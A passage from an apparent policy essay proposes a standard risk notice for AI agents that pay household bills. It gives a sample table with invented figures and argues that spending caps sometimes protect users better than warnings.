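The letter is about toys, so it understandably leaves out bank permissions and refunds. It also doesn't propose a standard format, and a parent in a shop would find it hard to compare six long letters to the Senate.

Perault points out that the First Amendment limits what a US law could require companies to disclose. Courts mainly allow the government to compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not too burdensome. A federal appeals court blocked a California requirement for companies to assess the risks their products posed to children, partly because it found the task too subjective. Spending caps, lists of permissions and counts of past mistakes are facts, so a requirement to disclose them would be harder to challenge than a requirement to predict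 future mistakes.

### A sample notice

Imagine an American app that pays household bills from a checking account. A typical user makes five payments a week through it, and 1 payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong place and can't be recovered. Its notice could look like this (the model, companies and numbers are all invented):

| Question | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Which AI does this app use? | Larch 4, made by Larch Labs. We switched to it on November 2. |
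| What can it do? | Read your checking account and pay anyone from it. It asks you first if a payment is over $500 or goes to someone new. |
| What is the most I can lose? | $2,000 in any 30 days, until you stop it. Your bank enforces this limit, and the AI can't change it. |
| How often does it go wrong? | Out of 1,000 people who use the app for a year, about 26 have a payment go to the wrong place and can't get it back. The typical amount is $1,200. |
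| How do you know? | We counted 200 of these mistakes in 2 million payments since November 2. There may be others that nobody reported. |
| Who pays? | We refund the first $500 of each mistake. Your bank may refuse to refund the rest, because you gave the app access. |
| How do I stop it? | Press "Pause" here, then tell your bank that the app may no longer make payments. |

The figure of 26 comes from 260 payments a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a costly mistake. The company could truthfully write "99.99% of payments reach the right place" instead, but few people would work out from this that about 1 user in 40 has a costly mistake each year. Counting affected users also makes it easier to compare apps that make different numbers of payments.

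A new model causes a problem for the fourth row. Suppose Larch 4 has made only 5,000 payments, all correct. By the rule of three, its failure rate could be as high as 3 in 5,000, which would affect about 144 of every 1,000 users in a year. "No mistakes in 5,000 payments" is true but much too reassuring, but "up to 144 in 1,000" would make Larch 4 look worse than an old model with 200 known mistakes. "We don't know yet, because this model is new" is more honest than either number alone, and the company could keep the cap low until it has more data.

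The notice belongs on the screen where the user grants access, above the button and in type as large as the text around it. Linking to the notice instead would repeat the mistake of the CFD apps. The app should show the notice again when the model or a permission changes, with the change marked, but not before every payment.

The app maker should also test whether people understand the notice. It could show the notice to 500 people and the app's ordinary permission screen to another 500, then ask both groups what they could lose and who would pay. In the Yonder survey, only 40% of respondents knew that they had no formal remedy for bad advice from a chatbot. If no more than 40% of the people shown the notice could say who pays for a wrong payment, the app maker would need to rewrite it. The app maker should also record which spending cap people choose, because someone can answer every question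 correctly and still accept the default cap.

### What the notice can't convey

The number 26 is an average, and it will be far too low for some users if the mistakes cluster, for instance among people who have several payees with similar names. An app maker that knows who these users are should warn them separately or require approval for their payments.

The notice is also based on past data, so it doesn't account for a bad model update or a new kind of attack. It doesn't guarantee that the company could pay its $500 refunds if thousands of payments went wrong at once.

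A number also doesn't show whether a user could manage without the money. The notice could include the question "Could you pay your bills this month if $2,000 disappeared?" and suggest a lower cap to anyone who answers no.

### When a limit works better than a warning

A warning can help a user decide whether to install the bill-paying app, but it can't help them predict which of next year's 260 payments will go wrong. When users can't recognise a mistake in time and a single mistake could do serious harm, the app maker should limit the possible damage and explain the limit in the warning.

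In the example, the company could lower the standard cap from $2,000 to $500. Its refund would then cover any single mistake in full, and it could answer "Who pays?" with just "We do". Most people's rent is more than $500, so the user could approve her landlord's account once and have the bank allow one larger payment to it each month. An unexpected $900 repair bill would still exceed the cap, so she would have to make that payment herself. That would take her a few minutes, which seems worth it to avoid a possible loss of $1,500.

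Limits fail if companies can easily talk customers out of them. The FCA warns that some CFD firms pressure people to claim that they are professional investors, who lose the retail protections. A payment app could apply similar pressure by showing a "raise your limit" button whenever a bill exceeds the cap. Requiring a 24-hour wait before any increase and barring the agent from suggesting one would make this harder.

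For other choices, a warning is better than a ban. People reasonably disagree about whether to show an app their spending history or use a model made in China, and a ban would take that choice away from those who don't mind. If an agent sometimes picks a disappointing restaurant or pays £3 too much for toothpaste, a short notice is enough, since the user will usually notice the mistake and can switch to another app.
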